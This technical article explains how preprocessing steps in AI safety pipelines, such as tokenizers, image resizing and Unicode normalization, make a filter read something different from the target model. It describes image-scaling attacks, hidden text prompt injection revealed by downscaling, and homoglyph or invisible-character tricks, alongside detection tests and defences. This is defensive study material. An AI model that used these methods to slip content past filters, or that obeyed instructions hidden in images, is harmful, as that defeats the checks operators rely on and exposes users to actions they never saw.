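# Attacks on the preprocessing stages of layered AI safety filters

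## The steps an input passes through before a safety filter judges it

A safety filter is a classifier or rule that decides whether an input to an AI service, or an output from it, may pass. Companies place these filters around the target model, the AI model that answers the user. In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, a set of classification models checks both the prompt and the completion for harmful content, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the same layout as the usual one in production systems, with a prompt filter before the target model and a response filter after it, each requiring a separate run of a neural network.

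Diagrams of this layout tend to omit the preprocessing steps, which change or label an input before a filter or model reads it. A neural network takes in numbers in a fixed format, so a typed message or a photo file has to be converted first. Preprocessing steps don't judge whether an input is harmful or write an answer. Most consist of fixed rules or simple arithmetic, although some, such as the program that guesses a text's language, are small trained classifiers. The whole chain of preprocessing steps, safety filters and target model is called a pipeline.

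An attacker can look for harmful content that a filter misclassifies, or exploit the preprocessing so that the filter receives something different from what the target model receives. In the second case, the quality of the filter hardly matters. Tracing two harmless inputs shows how this difference arises.

### A text message

Suppose a user types "Can you polish my Polish résumé today?" and accidentally puts two spaces before the last word. The service receives the message as bytes and decodes them into characters. If the sender and the service use the same encoding, the decoded text matches what the user typed.

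Many services then guess the text's language. This step doesn't change the text, but the resulting label, such as "English", may determine where the text goes next. For example, *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) sends English text straight to the safety filter and other text through a translator first.

The input then goes to the tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) a model reads. The *Tokenizer* reference page from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used open-source AI software, lists four stages. A normalizer cleans up the characters, and a pre-tokenizer cuts the cleaned text into rough words. A component the page calls the model, which is not a neural network, splits those words into pieces from its vocabulary and replaces each piece with an ID number. A post-processor adds markers, for instance at the start and end of the text.

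Most of the loss happens in the first two stages, and the amount depends on the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* demonstrates this on short greetings. The tokenizer of uncased BERT, an older and small language model that developers still adapt into classifiers, lower-cases the text, strips accents and ignores repeated spaces. Under those rules, the example message becomes "can you polish my polish resume today?", in eight pieces before any further splitting. The verb "polish" and the nationality "Polish" are now identical, and "résumé" is spelled like the verb "resume". GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the capitals, the accents and the stray space, which becomes a ninth piece.

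A text can also be too long for a model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. Hugging Face's *Preprocess* describes truncation, which cuts a sequence down to that maximum, as a standard option. The résumé message is short enough to avoid truncation, though some filters read at most 512 tokens.

The filter then turns the tokens into a verdict. Some filters output a score or a label directly. Others write text that rule-based code has to interpret, so they rely on such code both before and after the learned model. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), for example, a small guard model writes a free-form assessment, and pattern-matching code extracts one of the labels "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial" from it.

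If the filter approves a message, the target model may receive either the original or the preprocessed version. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which tests filters for the Bangla language, sends it the original prompt. This is sensible for the user, who wants "Polish" to keep its capital letter. But the target model then applies its own tokenizer, and the result may not match what the filter read. For example, the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4 models preserves whitespace, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

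### A photograph

Suppose the user also attaches a photograph of a street market, 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high. A sign near the left edge shows a bakery's name in letters 30 pixels tall. Decoding turns the file into a grid of coloured pixels. Metadata, such as the date and the camera model, stops at this step. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, states that Claude models do not receive it. OpenAI states the same for its own models and adds that they do not process original file names.

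A pipeline with single-purpose filters also sends the message to a text filter and the picture to an image filter, so neither filter judges the two together. Google's image filter ShieldGemma 2, for example, reads one image together with a written policy, and the ShieldGemma Team's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) lists conversations that interleave text and images as outside the filter's scope.

Resizing comes next and removes most of the picture. The table shows what remains of the market photograph, calculated from the published rules for several filters and models. CLIP, in the first row, is an image model that developers often build classifiers on.

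| Component | What it receives (pixels) | Share of original pixel count |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with CLIP's default preprocessing | 224 × 224, centre only | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 896 × 896 | 9.7% |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,456 × 819 | 14% |
| Gemma 4, largest image budget | 2,112 × 1,200 | 31% |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,576 × 1,449 | 45% |
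| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 3,840 × 2,160 | 100% |

The result for the bakery sign varies widely from row to row. According to the documentation for the software library Bumblebee, CLIP's defaults shrink the shorter edge to 224 pixels and then keep only a central square. For a photograph of this shape, the crop removes 44% of the width, including the sign. ShieldGemma 2 inherits a fixed square input size from its parent model, Gemma 3. A plain resize to that square shrinks the width by a factor of 4.3 and the height by 2.4, which leaves the letters about 12 pixels tall and squeezed sideways. In Claude's high-resolution tier, the letters are 20 pixels tall.

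Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that text can become unreadable and small objects can disappear when the input image is large or far from square. It describes an optional fix that cuts the image into several crops and resizes each one. Gemma 4 roughly keeps the image's proportions instead of resizing it to a fixed square, within a budget of 70 to 1,120 image tokens.

After resizing, software rescales the pixel values, and the model divides the image into small patches (28 by 28 pixels for Claude). The large losses of information happen before these steps.

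### Two readings of one input

Some notation makes the problem precise. Let *x* be the raw input, *t* the preprocessing in front of a filter, and *u* the preprocessing in front of the target model. The filter *f* reads *t(x)* and returns a score between 0 and 1. The service blocks the input if

*f(t(x))* ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Otherwise the target model reads *u(x)*. For the résumé message, *t(x)* might be the eight lower-case pieces and *u(x)* the nine pieces with capitals and accents. A pipeline with several filters has a separate *t* for each.

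Now imagine a perfect judge *h*, which returns 1 if the text or picture in front of it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Protection can fail whenever

*h(t(x))* = 0 and *h(u(x))* = 1.

In this case, even a perfect filter, with *f* = *h*, would pass the input, because *t(x)* is harmless. The input may still cause no harm, because the target model may refuse or a response filter may catch the answer. The opposite mismatch, with *h(t(x))* = 1 and *h(u(x))* = 0, causes a service to block a harmless input.

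If preprocessing maps two inputs to the same result, a collision in which *t(x)* = *t(x′)*, then *f* must give both the same score. If *u(x)* is harmless and *u(x′)* is harmful, the operator can only block both or pass both, and neither more training data for the filter nor a different τ will change that. Separating the two inputs requires changing *t* or adding a check that reads something other than *t(x)*.

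### Parser differentials

Computer security researchers call this kind of mismatch a parser differential. A parser is a program that reads input in some format and works out its structure. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, a Dartmouth College survey by Ali and Smith, defines a parser differential as a case in which two or more parsers interpret the same input differently, and traces eighteen examples to their causes.

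The Android operating system had two parsers for application packages. One, written in Java, verified a package, and the other, written in C++, extracted its files. The verifier misread a length field and could therefore look for a file's data in the wrong place. As a result, Android could verify one set of bytes and install another. The verifier corresponds closely to the safety filter in an AI pipeline, and the extractor to the target model.

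Ali and Smith find the simplest theory of such bugs too narrow. In that theory, both parsers accept the same valid input but build different parse trees (structured representations of the input). In many real cases, though, the input breaks the format's rules and both parsers should have rejected it. In others, the trees match but the programs interpret them differently. Programs also often convert an input to a canonical form, a single representation for all equivalent inputs, but two programs may define that form differently. Ali and Smith therefore recommend comparing these intermediate forms as well as the trees. The recommendation applies directly here because *t(x)* and *u(x)* are intermediate forms.

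The analogy has a limit. The Android verifier misread a number in the file, an error a programmer could correct. But no specification sets the right size for a photograph or determines whether a tokenizer should distinguish capital letters from lowercase. A filter that shrinks pictures to a square and a target model that does not may both be working as designed. In that case, neither component has a bug to patch, and the fault lies in combining them. AI pipelines do have one advantage over programs in general. Ali and Smith point out that real programs often scatter their parsing code so widely that nobody can extract a clean tree to compare. A tokenizer or resizing step outputs a plain list of numbers, which an operator can store and inspect.

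### Loss, creation and misrouting

Preprocessing can undermine a filter in three distinct ways.

A step may discard information, as when the market photograph lost its bakery sign and the résumé lost its accents. The loss matters for safety only if *u* keeps what *t* discards, because the target model cannot act on information that both discard.

A step may also create content that was not visible before. For example, shrinking a photograph of a finely striped shirt can produce broad wavy bands that are not on the shirt. This effect, called aliasing, occurs when software samples an image too coarsely. If the filter and the target model read the image at different sizes, a pattern may appear in *u(x)* but not in *t(x)*, or the reverse. Inspecting the original file more closely does not help much, because the pattern appears only later in the pipeline.

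Finally, a step may send the input to the wrong filter. Suppose a routing step *r* picks one of the filters *f*₁ to *fₙ*, so that the verdict comes from filter number *r(x)*. A French message mislabeled as English may reach a filter trained only on English examples. The text is unchanged, and *t(x)* and *u(x)* may be identical.

This last case shows why comparing the two readings is not a complete test. The comparison can reveal loss and creation, but an operator who finds that *t(x)* equals *u(x)* still doesn't know whether the right filter was used.

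### Why filters need their own preprocessing

The main obstacle to the obvious remedy, having the filter read each input the same way as the target model, is the computing and time it would take. A filter has to process every message, nearly all of them harmless, while the user waits, so operators want it small. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and Meta expects developers with limited hardware and English-only traffic to prefer the smaller one despite its slightly lower detection rate. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that the smaller version cuts delay and computation by 75%. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, some 1,400 times as many as the 22-million-parameter filter. Image filters are larger but still small compared with that model. ShieldGemma 2 has 4 billion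 parameters, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a filter with 2 billion for real-time use.

Overhead varies by filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) finds that most of the filters it measured add little, but more thorough filters need more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons, increased compute use by 23%. A stronger successor that reads each answer together with its question used about 50% more compute than the researchers' version of the earlier system. Anthropic then put a smaller filter, about a third of the size of the main one, in front and passed on only the tenth of traffic that it flagged. Together with other optimizations, this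 cut the successor's compute use by a factor of 5.4.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) takes the idea further with three stages: a list of text patterns, a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and a larger neural network for the remaining cases. Each stage blocks the input, allows it, or escalates it. This saves computation, but each added stage may bring another *t*.

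A smaller model has its own preprocessing because it was trained on inputs in a particular format. Hugging Face advises developers to use a pretrained model's own tokenizer, so that text splits as it did in training, and says that when they train a vision model further, they must prepare images exactly as in its original training. The target model's tokens would usually be useless to a filter because their ID numbers refer to a different vocabulary. By default, then, *t* and *u* differ unless developers deliberately make them match.

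A filter and target model that receive the same image can stop doing so when one of them is replaced. ShieldGemma 2 is built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which shares its image encoder with the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. When ShieldGemma 2 screens inputs for one of those larger models and the optional crops are switched off, both models receive the same square image. If Gemma 4 replaces the target model, the filter still receives the square image, but the target model receives something else. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* recommends the filter as an input check for vision-language models in general, so such pairings are to be expected.

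One type of filter, the linear probe, avoids this problem. It is a very simple classifier that reads the target model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes anyway while processing a request, so *t* and *u* are the same by construction. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues uses a probe as its first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier in its second. It requires less than a fortieth of the computation of the successor system described above. However, a probe needs access to the target model's internals, which a developer who rents a model through an online interface does not have.

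### Measuring success and error

The attack success rate, one of two measures that recur in the research on pipelines, is the number of successful attack attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The rate depends on what counts as success. Against a whole pipeline, an attempt succeeds only if it passes the input filter, draws a harmful answer from the target model and gets that answer past any response filter. Many researchers have tested attacks on the target model alone. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* finds that current filters often block these attacks, especially those not designed with filters in mind, so such tests probably overstate the danger to a deployed service.

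The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly flags. It matters because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. *ShieldGemma 2* reports that, in a test on dangerous images, its filter wrongly flagged 11.3% of harmless pictures, against 6.2% for the unmodified Gemma 3, but caught all the harmful ones, while Gemma 3 caught 80%. The test set contained few harmful images, so the difference in detection rates is less certain. An operator can trade one error for the other by changing the threshold τ. For live services, companies often report the share of all traffic that a filter flags, which is close to the false positive rate as long as attacks are rare. Anthropic reduced that share from 0.38% to 0.05%.

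A success rate over a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how well a filter resists an adaptive attacker, who changes the input in response to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore paid people to search for weaknesses and counted the serious ones per query. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the earlier classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the successor, which reads question and answer together. The rate fell by about half, but with only two serious weaknesses found in the successor, the true improvement could be much larger or smaller.

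## Image resizing

Software can shrink an image in several ways, so two components can receive different versions of the same image even when both versions are the same size. Some methods use every pixel of the original, while others skip most of them. The method determines how closely the smaller image resembles the original and whether an attacker can deliberately make them look different.

### Downscaling as a weighted sum

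Downscaling software computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted sum of pixels in the large one. Common libraries shrink an image in one direction and then in the other, so a single row of pixels is enough to show the method. Let *s* be the source row, *d* the shrunken row, and β the scaling factor, which is the length of *s* divided by the length of *d*. Then

*d*ₚ = Σᵤ *w*(*g*(*p*) − *u*) · *s*ᵤ,

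where *g*(*p*) is the point in the source row that corresponds to output pixel *p*. These points lie β pixels apart. The function *w*, called the kernel, weights each source pixel by its distance from that point, and the weights for one output pixel add up to 1. The kernel's width σ is the length of the stretch of source pixels it covers.

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) expresses the common methods in this form. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the closest source pixel, so σ is 1. In its basic form, bilinear scaling blends the two closest pixels, and bicubic scaling fits a smooth curve through four. Area averaging gives equal weight to every pixel in the stretch that the output pixel replaces, so σ equals β.

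Take a row of 12 pixels from a photograph of two thin dark wires in front of a pale wall, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

210, 210, 210, 30, 210, 210, 210, 30, 210, 210, 210, 210

Shrinking the row to two pixels gives β = 6. Each output pixel replaces a block of six, and its sampling point falls midway between the block's third and fourth pixels. Both are equally close, so this example assumes that nearest-neighbour scaling takes the fourth. The bicubic weights below come from one common version of bicubic scaling.

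| Method | Weights within each block of six | First output pixel | Second output pixel | Source pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 30 | 210 | 2 of 12 |
| Bilinear, width 2 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 120 | 210 | 4 of 12 |
| Bicubic, width 4 | 0, −1/16, 9/16, 9/16, −1/16, 0 | 109 | 221 | 8 of 12 |
| Area averaging | 1/6 each | 180 | 180 | 12 of 12 |

Both blocks contain one wire, but only area averaging gives them the same brightness. Nearest-neighbour scaling turns the first block almost black and loses the second wire. The bicubic result of 221 is brighter than any pixel in the source row because some of the bicubic weights are negative.

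Nearest-neighbour scaling skips ten of the pixels, so they could take any values without changing its output. A huge number of different rows therefore shrink to the same two pixels. Many rows also share the same output under area averaging, but every pixel affects the result, and changing any one of them by 60 changes an output pixel by 10.

### Aliasing and kernel width

According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, regular samples can capture a repeating pattern only if they fall at least twice in each repetition. Samples taken every six pixels can therefore represent patterns that repeat every 12 pixels or more. Finer patterns turn into false ones, like the bands on the striped shirt. If the shirt's stripes repeat every seven pixels, each sample lands one pixel earlier in the stripe cycle than the last. The sampled values then repeat only every seven samples, or 42 source pixels,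 so the small image shows bands six times as broad as the real stripes.

A kernel reduces aliasing by blending neighbouring pixels before the software samples them. It can do this properly only if it is wide enough to leave no gaps between sampling points, which is why the ratio of σ to β matters. If σ is smaller than β, the software ignores some pixels altogether. Quiring and colleagues bound the share *r* of source pixels that count, using the horizontal and vertical values of each quantity:

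*r* ≤ (σₕ σᵥ) / (βₕ βᵥ).

When the market photograph is reduced from 2,160 to 224 pixels in height, β is about 9.6 in both directions. Nearest-neighbour scaling would use 1.1% of the pixels, a bilinear kernel of width 2 at most 4.3%, and a bicubic kernel of width 4 at most 17%. If the kernel width is fixed, doubling the photograph's width and height would cut each of these shares to a quarter, so higher-resolution cameras make the problem worse.

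Scaling methods with the same name can have different kernel widths in different libraries. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used imaging libraries, in versions current around 2020. The bilinear and bicubic kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow had fixed widths of 2 and 4. Pillow, the third library, widened all its kernels except nearest-neighbour in proportion to the scaling factor β, so its bilinear and bicubic kernels had widths of 2β and 4β. All three libraries had an area method of width β.

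Developers usually use whichever of these libraries their framework uses. At the time, PyTorch used Pillow and Caffe used OpenCV, and both defaulted to bilinear scaling. A filter built in one framework and a target model built in the other could both resize an image bilinearly to 224 pixels and end up with different results. Comparing their configuration files would not reveal this parser differential.

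### Image-scaling attacks

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) first showed that an attacker could exploit the resizing step, using images whose apparent content changed when software shrank them. The images affected mainstream web browsers and classifiers built on popular frameworks. The images also caused obvious errors in cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the researchers did not know how those services resized images.

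An image-scaling attack can work even when the classifier correctly describes the image it receives, because resizing has changed what that image shows. The attack therefore doesn't depend on any weakness in the classifier. The better-known adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that exploit what a particular network has learned, and developers can try to train a network to withstand them.

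In 2020, Quiring and colleagues explained why the attack succeeded on so many systems, which the 2019 work had not done. An attacker can control the small image by changing only the few pixels that the resizing algorithm weights heavily, while the remaining pixels keep the large image looking normal. The researchers describe the attack as targeted aliasing.

Their experiments separately tested two conditions that an attack has to meet. The classifier must classify the small image as the attacker intends, and a person looking at the full-size image must not notice anything. They used 600 manipulated photographs, with scaling factors from 2 to 10, and a standard image classifier. The attack met the first condition in almost all cases, and the lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. To test the second condition, 36 people named what they saw in samples of the images. With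 OpenCV and TensorFlow, most manipulations went unnoticed once the scaling factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, the participants spotted the hidden content every time, because these methods use wider kernels and the attack had to alter so many pixels that the changes became visible.

In these experiments a person and a classifier interpret the same image differently, whereas in a safety pipeline the interpretations that differ are those of the filter and the target model. The user study therefore understates the risk when the attacker uploads the image and nobody looks at it. The manipulation doesn't have to be invisible to people in that case, so Pillow loses the main advantage it had in the study.

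Scaling factors vary widely among current components. For the market photograph, the factor is 9.6 for a classifier with CLIP's default input size, but only 1.5 for Claude's high-resolution tier. Whether the classifier is exposed depends on its library, since a kernel that widens with β covers every pixel at any factor. Small filters tend to have small inputs, so a fixed-width kernel creates the greatest vulnerability when it resizes images for the filter.

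It is unclear how often anyone has used the technique outside research. In a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, Konrad Rieck, who worked on the root-cause analysis, said that nobody had yet reported a case.

### Detecting manipulated images

An operator who cannot change the resizing step can try to recognize manipulated images and reject them. Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, proposed three tests for this purpose:

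- Shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. An ordinary photograph comes back blurred but recognizable, while a manipulated one comes back as a different picture.
- Replace each small neighbourhood of pixels with its darkest value. This tends to expose the planted pixels, so a manipulated image changes more than an ordinary one.
- Convert the image into its spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly patterns of each fineness occur in it. Planted pixels sit on a regular grid and leave bright peaks in this spectrum.

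Kim and colleagues set their thresholds on one collection of images and evaluated them on another. Together, the three tests were 99.9% accurate when the defender knew the attack algorithm and 99.8% accurate when the defender did not. In the second case, the detector accepted 0.3% of manipulated images and rejected 0.1% of ordinary ones. Checking an image took less than 174 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

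Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, later ran the earlier tests individually against more libraries and scaling methods and got more mixed results. They calibrated each test to flag about 1% of harmless images. The shrink-and-enlarge comparison reached 98.5% accuracy in its best form, while the darkest-value filter reached 85% at best. The frequency test scored 50%, no better than chance. It counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, and ordinary photographs have peaks too, produced by features such as the bars of a car's radiator grille.

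The 2023 study improved on the frequency test by using the sizes of the incoming image and the model's input. An operator knows both and can calculate from them exactly where a scaling attack would leave its peaks. Two tests built on this idea reached 99.9% and 100%. Another new test, which reached 99.8%, used neighbouring pixels to repair the pixels that the scaling method would read, then measured how much the image changed.

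Those figures apply when the attack replaces the whole picture. When it altered only a small patch, the best frequency test fell to 90% and the best direct pixel-comparison test to 76%. Every earlier method dropped to roughly chance. Small patches may well be the more relevant case for a safety filter, since a short piece of text or a small symbol can make an image harmful.

Adaptive attacks reversed the ranking of the tests. By disguising the traces that the test looks for, the researchers cut the accuracy of the test that had scored 100% to about 50%, while 98% of the whole-picture attacks still changed the classifier's verdict. Tests that compare pixels should be harder to evade, because enlarging uses every pixel of the small image, so hidden content that appears on shrinking carries over into the comparison. The researchers based this argument on the libraries' code and on earlier tests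 of the repair filters, and ran no new attack against the pixel-based detectors. They also excluded a 2022 approach by Gao and colleagues that exploits the resizing step and the classifier together. Quiring and colleagues recommend using both kinds of detector, alongside measures that prevent the attack.

False alarms are also an obstacle for a live service. A detector that flags 1% of harmless images would stop 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's filters do, which flag 0.05%. Some of the new tests raised no false alarms on about 290 harmless images, but their true rate could still be as high as 1%. An operator would need to test tens of thousands of ordinary uploads to establish a rate as low as Anthropic's.

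### Hidden text and current AI products

The early attacks tried to make a classifier mistake one object for another. Current models also read and sometimes follow text inside pictures, which gives an attacker more to gain. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which reports that resizing in several AI products, most of them Google's, could reveal to the model instructions that a user would not see in the full-size image.

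Google acknowledged the research but treated the problem as a risk of turning off safeguards, not as a vulnerability in its default configuration. The most serious demonstration relied on a setup that let the model act without the user's approval. But Trail of Bits says this was the default for connecting a third-party service, so a user could have had it without turning anything off.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 58.75% in an image test. Success meant that a model reported text only after the image had shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Web agents, however, took the attacker's intended kind of action in only about 4% of trials.

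### When resizing removes a protection

Resizing can also defeat changes made to protect an image. Some photographers and private individuals add a faint pattern, called a protective perturbation, to a picture before sharing it. The pattern is meant to make AI editing tools fail if somebody tries to turn the picture into a forgery. Most of these tools shrink a large photograph before editing it, and the owner doesn't know by how much.

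Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that this first resizing step removes much of the protection. A perturbation computed at full resolution resembles fine random noise, which a good kernel smooths away. Shrinking the picture by a factor *s* in each direction leaves only 1/*s*² of the noise's energy, so halving the width and height removes three quarters of it. Guo and colleagues also scored how different an edit of the protected photograph looked from an edit of the unprotected one, with 0 meaning identical. The score fell from 0.157 without resizing to 0.077 at a factor of two and 0.044 at a factor of three.

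Computing the perturbation on a smaller copy of the image helps only if the editor works near that size. The usual remedy is to optimize the protection over many random scales, but this favours the middle of the range over its ends. Guo and colleagues instead focus each optimization step mainly on the scales where the protection is currently weakest. On one current editor, their method scored 0.463 at its worst scale, compared with 0.192 for the best published method that uses random scales and at most 0.097 for methods computed at one megapixel.

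Protecting one large photograph takes about three minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and the pattern is somewhat more noticeable than those of the published methods at the same limit on pixel changes. The protection also remains vulnerable to JPEG compression, so a design meant to survive one preprocessing step may still fail at the next. In a smaller test, compression reduced the worst-case score from 0.398 to 0.150, and adding random noise before compression reduced it to as little as 0.077.

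The result also complicates the choice of kernel, because the smoothing that makes a scaling attack difficult also erases fine protective patterns. Smoothing removes fine detail whether the signal is hostile or benign.

### Fixes and their costs

Area averaging addresses the cause of the original attacks because it uses every pixel and weights them all equally. Quiring and colleagues recommend it but note two drawbacks. It takes longer than methods that skip most pixels, and equal weighting can blur details that a model needs. The extra time is small in an AI pipeline. Averaging the market photograph takes about 25 million additions, while one run of a filter with 4 billion parameters takes at least billions of operations. The extra time could matter more for a very small classifier that screens every upload.

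Compatibility is probably the larger problem. Kim and colleagues object that a new scaling method may not fit existing systems. A filter trained on images resized with one kernel may lose accuracy on images resized with another, so the operator has to test it again and perhaps retrain it. Traces of the attack also survive averaging. In the 2020 experiments, these traces were too weak to produce the attacker's intended result, but the classifier sometimes still misclassified the original picture.

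Quiring and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the scaling method unchanged. Before the image shrinks, a repair filter replaces each pixel the method will read with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours the method will also read. To control the median, an attacker has to change about half of the pixels in the neighbourhood, which is hard to do invisibly. The filter's computation grows with the square of the scaling factor. A faster version uses a random neighbour instead of the median but produces a rougher image. Kim and colleagues argue that any such repair also degrades harmless images, which was one of their reasons for preferring detection.

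Trail of Bits advises against relying on a search for the safest scaling method. This is compatible with the case for area averaging because the two positions concern different attacks. Averaging stops attacks that depend on a few heavily weighted pixels. It cannot stop a coarse pattern that people or models overlook at full size but recognize once the fine detail around it is gone, because averaging removes that detail. In defence tests by Zhao and colleagues, the attack success rate was 67% with area averaging and 68% without it. Blurring, compression and a median filter did no better.

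A consistency check did better in those tests. It compared what a model read in the full-size image with what it read in nine smaller copies, and rejected the image if text appeared consistently only in the copies. The check lowered the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attackers had adapted once, it lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of 70 harmless images, but with so few images, the true false positive rate could still be about 4%. The model must also read every image ten times, which makes the check a poor fit for operators who want cheap, fast filters. These success rates depend heavily on what counts as reading the text. Under a stricter criterion, the rate without any defence was 15.7% instead of 61.4%, and the check lowered it to 5.7%.

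Avoiding extreme reductions may also help. When Zhao and colleagues shrank their 512-pixel images to 336 pixels instead of 64, the success rate fell to 5.6%. Most components in current pipelines take images larger than 336 pixels. But the test changed both the final size and the scaling factor, which dropped from 8 to about 1.5, so it cannot show whether a 4,000-pixel photograph reduced to 500 pixels, also a factor of 8, would be safe.

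The simplest recommendation from Trail of Bits is to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. This suits a service with one model that accepts large images. In a pipeline with several filters, the limit would have to match the smallest input size. With a CLIP-based classifier in the chain, that means 224 by 224 pixels, too few to read most documents or street signs. A looser limit still reduces the largest scaling factor an attacker can reach. It also shifts some of the resizing to the user's device, so every component starts from the same smaller file. The drawbacks for users are lost detail and rejected photographs, since phones routinely take pictures of 10 megapixels or more.

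If an operator does shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends always showing the user the version that the model will receive, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The firm found that one Google product displayed the full-resolution image instead, which gave users false reassurance. A preview takes little computation and protects a person who uploads somebody else's picture in good faith. It doesn't help when the user is the attacker, or when an agent collects images from web pages with nobody watching. For such an agent, the nearest equivalent is a filter that checks the processed copy.

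Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's confirmation before text inside an image can trigger a sensitive operation. This would also limit the harm from hidden instructions that arrive by other routes, but it would interrupt the user. It works only where the harm is an action, such as sending private data to a stranger. When the answer itself is harmful, there is no action to confirm, and the service still depends on its filters having received the right image.

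## Unicode normalization

Two messages that look identical on a screen can consist of different characters. A character-by-character comparison then finds no match, and a safety filter may give the messages different scores. Text normalization converts such variants to one canonical form. The standard methods handle accents and typographic variants well, but they do not change the substitutions that researchers have most often used to mislead text classifiers.

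### Code points and the four forms

Unicode, the standard for nearly all modern text, assigns each character a number called a code point. The letter é has the code point U+00E9 (in hexadecimal), but a program can also encode it as two code points, a plain e (U+0065) and a combining accent (U+0301) that software draws above the e. "Résumé" therefore has six code points in the first form and eight in the second, although both look the same to a reader.

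The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, defines two kinds of equivalence in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). The two versions of é are canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalence is a weaker relation between characters that share a core meaning but may differ in appearance or behaviour. Examples include the ligature ﬁ (a single code point for a joined f and i), superscript digits and one-character fractions.

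All four normalization forms start by splitting characters into their parts as far as possible. NFD and NFC split only characters that have canonical equivalents, while NFKD and NFKC also replace compatibility characters. The software then puts combining marks in a fixed order. NFD and NFKD stop there, but NFC and NFKC also join letters and marks into single code points where Unicode provides them, though they don't turn an f and an i back into a ligature.

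| Text | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é, in either version | é (one code point) | e + accent (two) | é (one) | e + accent (two) |
| ﬁ ligature | unchanged (one) | unchanged (one) | f, i (two) | f, i (two) |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 | 25 |

NFC changes everyday text the least, because much of it is already in that form. The W3C, which sets web standards, recommends NFC for all content. None of the normalization forms changes ASCII, the basic set of unaccented English letters, digits and punctuation.

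The K forms permanently discard information. Applying NFC to text already normalized with NFKC leaves it unchanged, so no later step can restore the ligature or the superscript. If a filter's tokenizer applies NFKC and the target model's tokenizer applies NFC, the filter receives "25" while the target model receives "2⁵", even though both tokenizers follow the standard.

Joining texts can also undo normalization. Two texts that are each in NFC may not be in NFC when joined, because an accent at the start of the second can combine with a letter at the end of the first. AI services routinely combine a user's message with instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation, so they have to check the joins as well as normalize each piece on arrival.

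Differences between software versions cause less trouble. Since Unicode 4.1, the Consortium has guaranteed that a text normalizes the same way in every version that includes all of its characters. A component with old Unicode data can still leave a recently added character unchanged while a newer component changes it.

### What the forms leave unchanged

Normalization does not correct spelling, so "resumé" with one accent missing stays unchanged. It also does not merge homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different code points. For example, the Latin letter o, the Greek omicron and a Cyrillic letter are indistinguishable in most typefaces, but all four Unicode normalization forms keep them separate. *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating automatic transcription, makes the same point and advises evaluators to decide in advance how they expect a model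 to handle such characters.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides the separate data needed to handle homoglyphs. It assigns each character a prototype, which is one or more characters that represent everything with the same appearance. Software can then compute a "skeleton" of a text by converting it to NFD, deleting invisible characters, replacing each remaining character with its prototype and applying NFD again. Right-to-left text needs some reordering first. Two texts count as confusable if their skeletons match.

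The Consortium designed this method for identifiers such as user names and web addresses. A website can refuse a new user name if its skeleton matches that of an existing name. The skeleton is only a key for comparison and is hard to read. In the Consortium's example, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case l. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so a stored one may become outdated.

Unicode contains invisible formatting characters that have no width of their own but control how neighbouring letters join or in which direction text runs. The normalization forms generally leave these characters in place, so deleting them is a separate operation. According to *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, language models can read and act on some characters that people cannot see.

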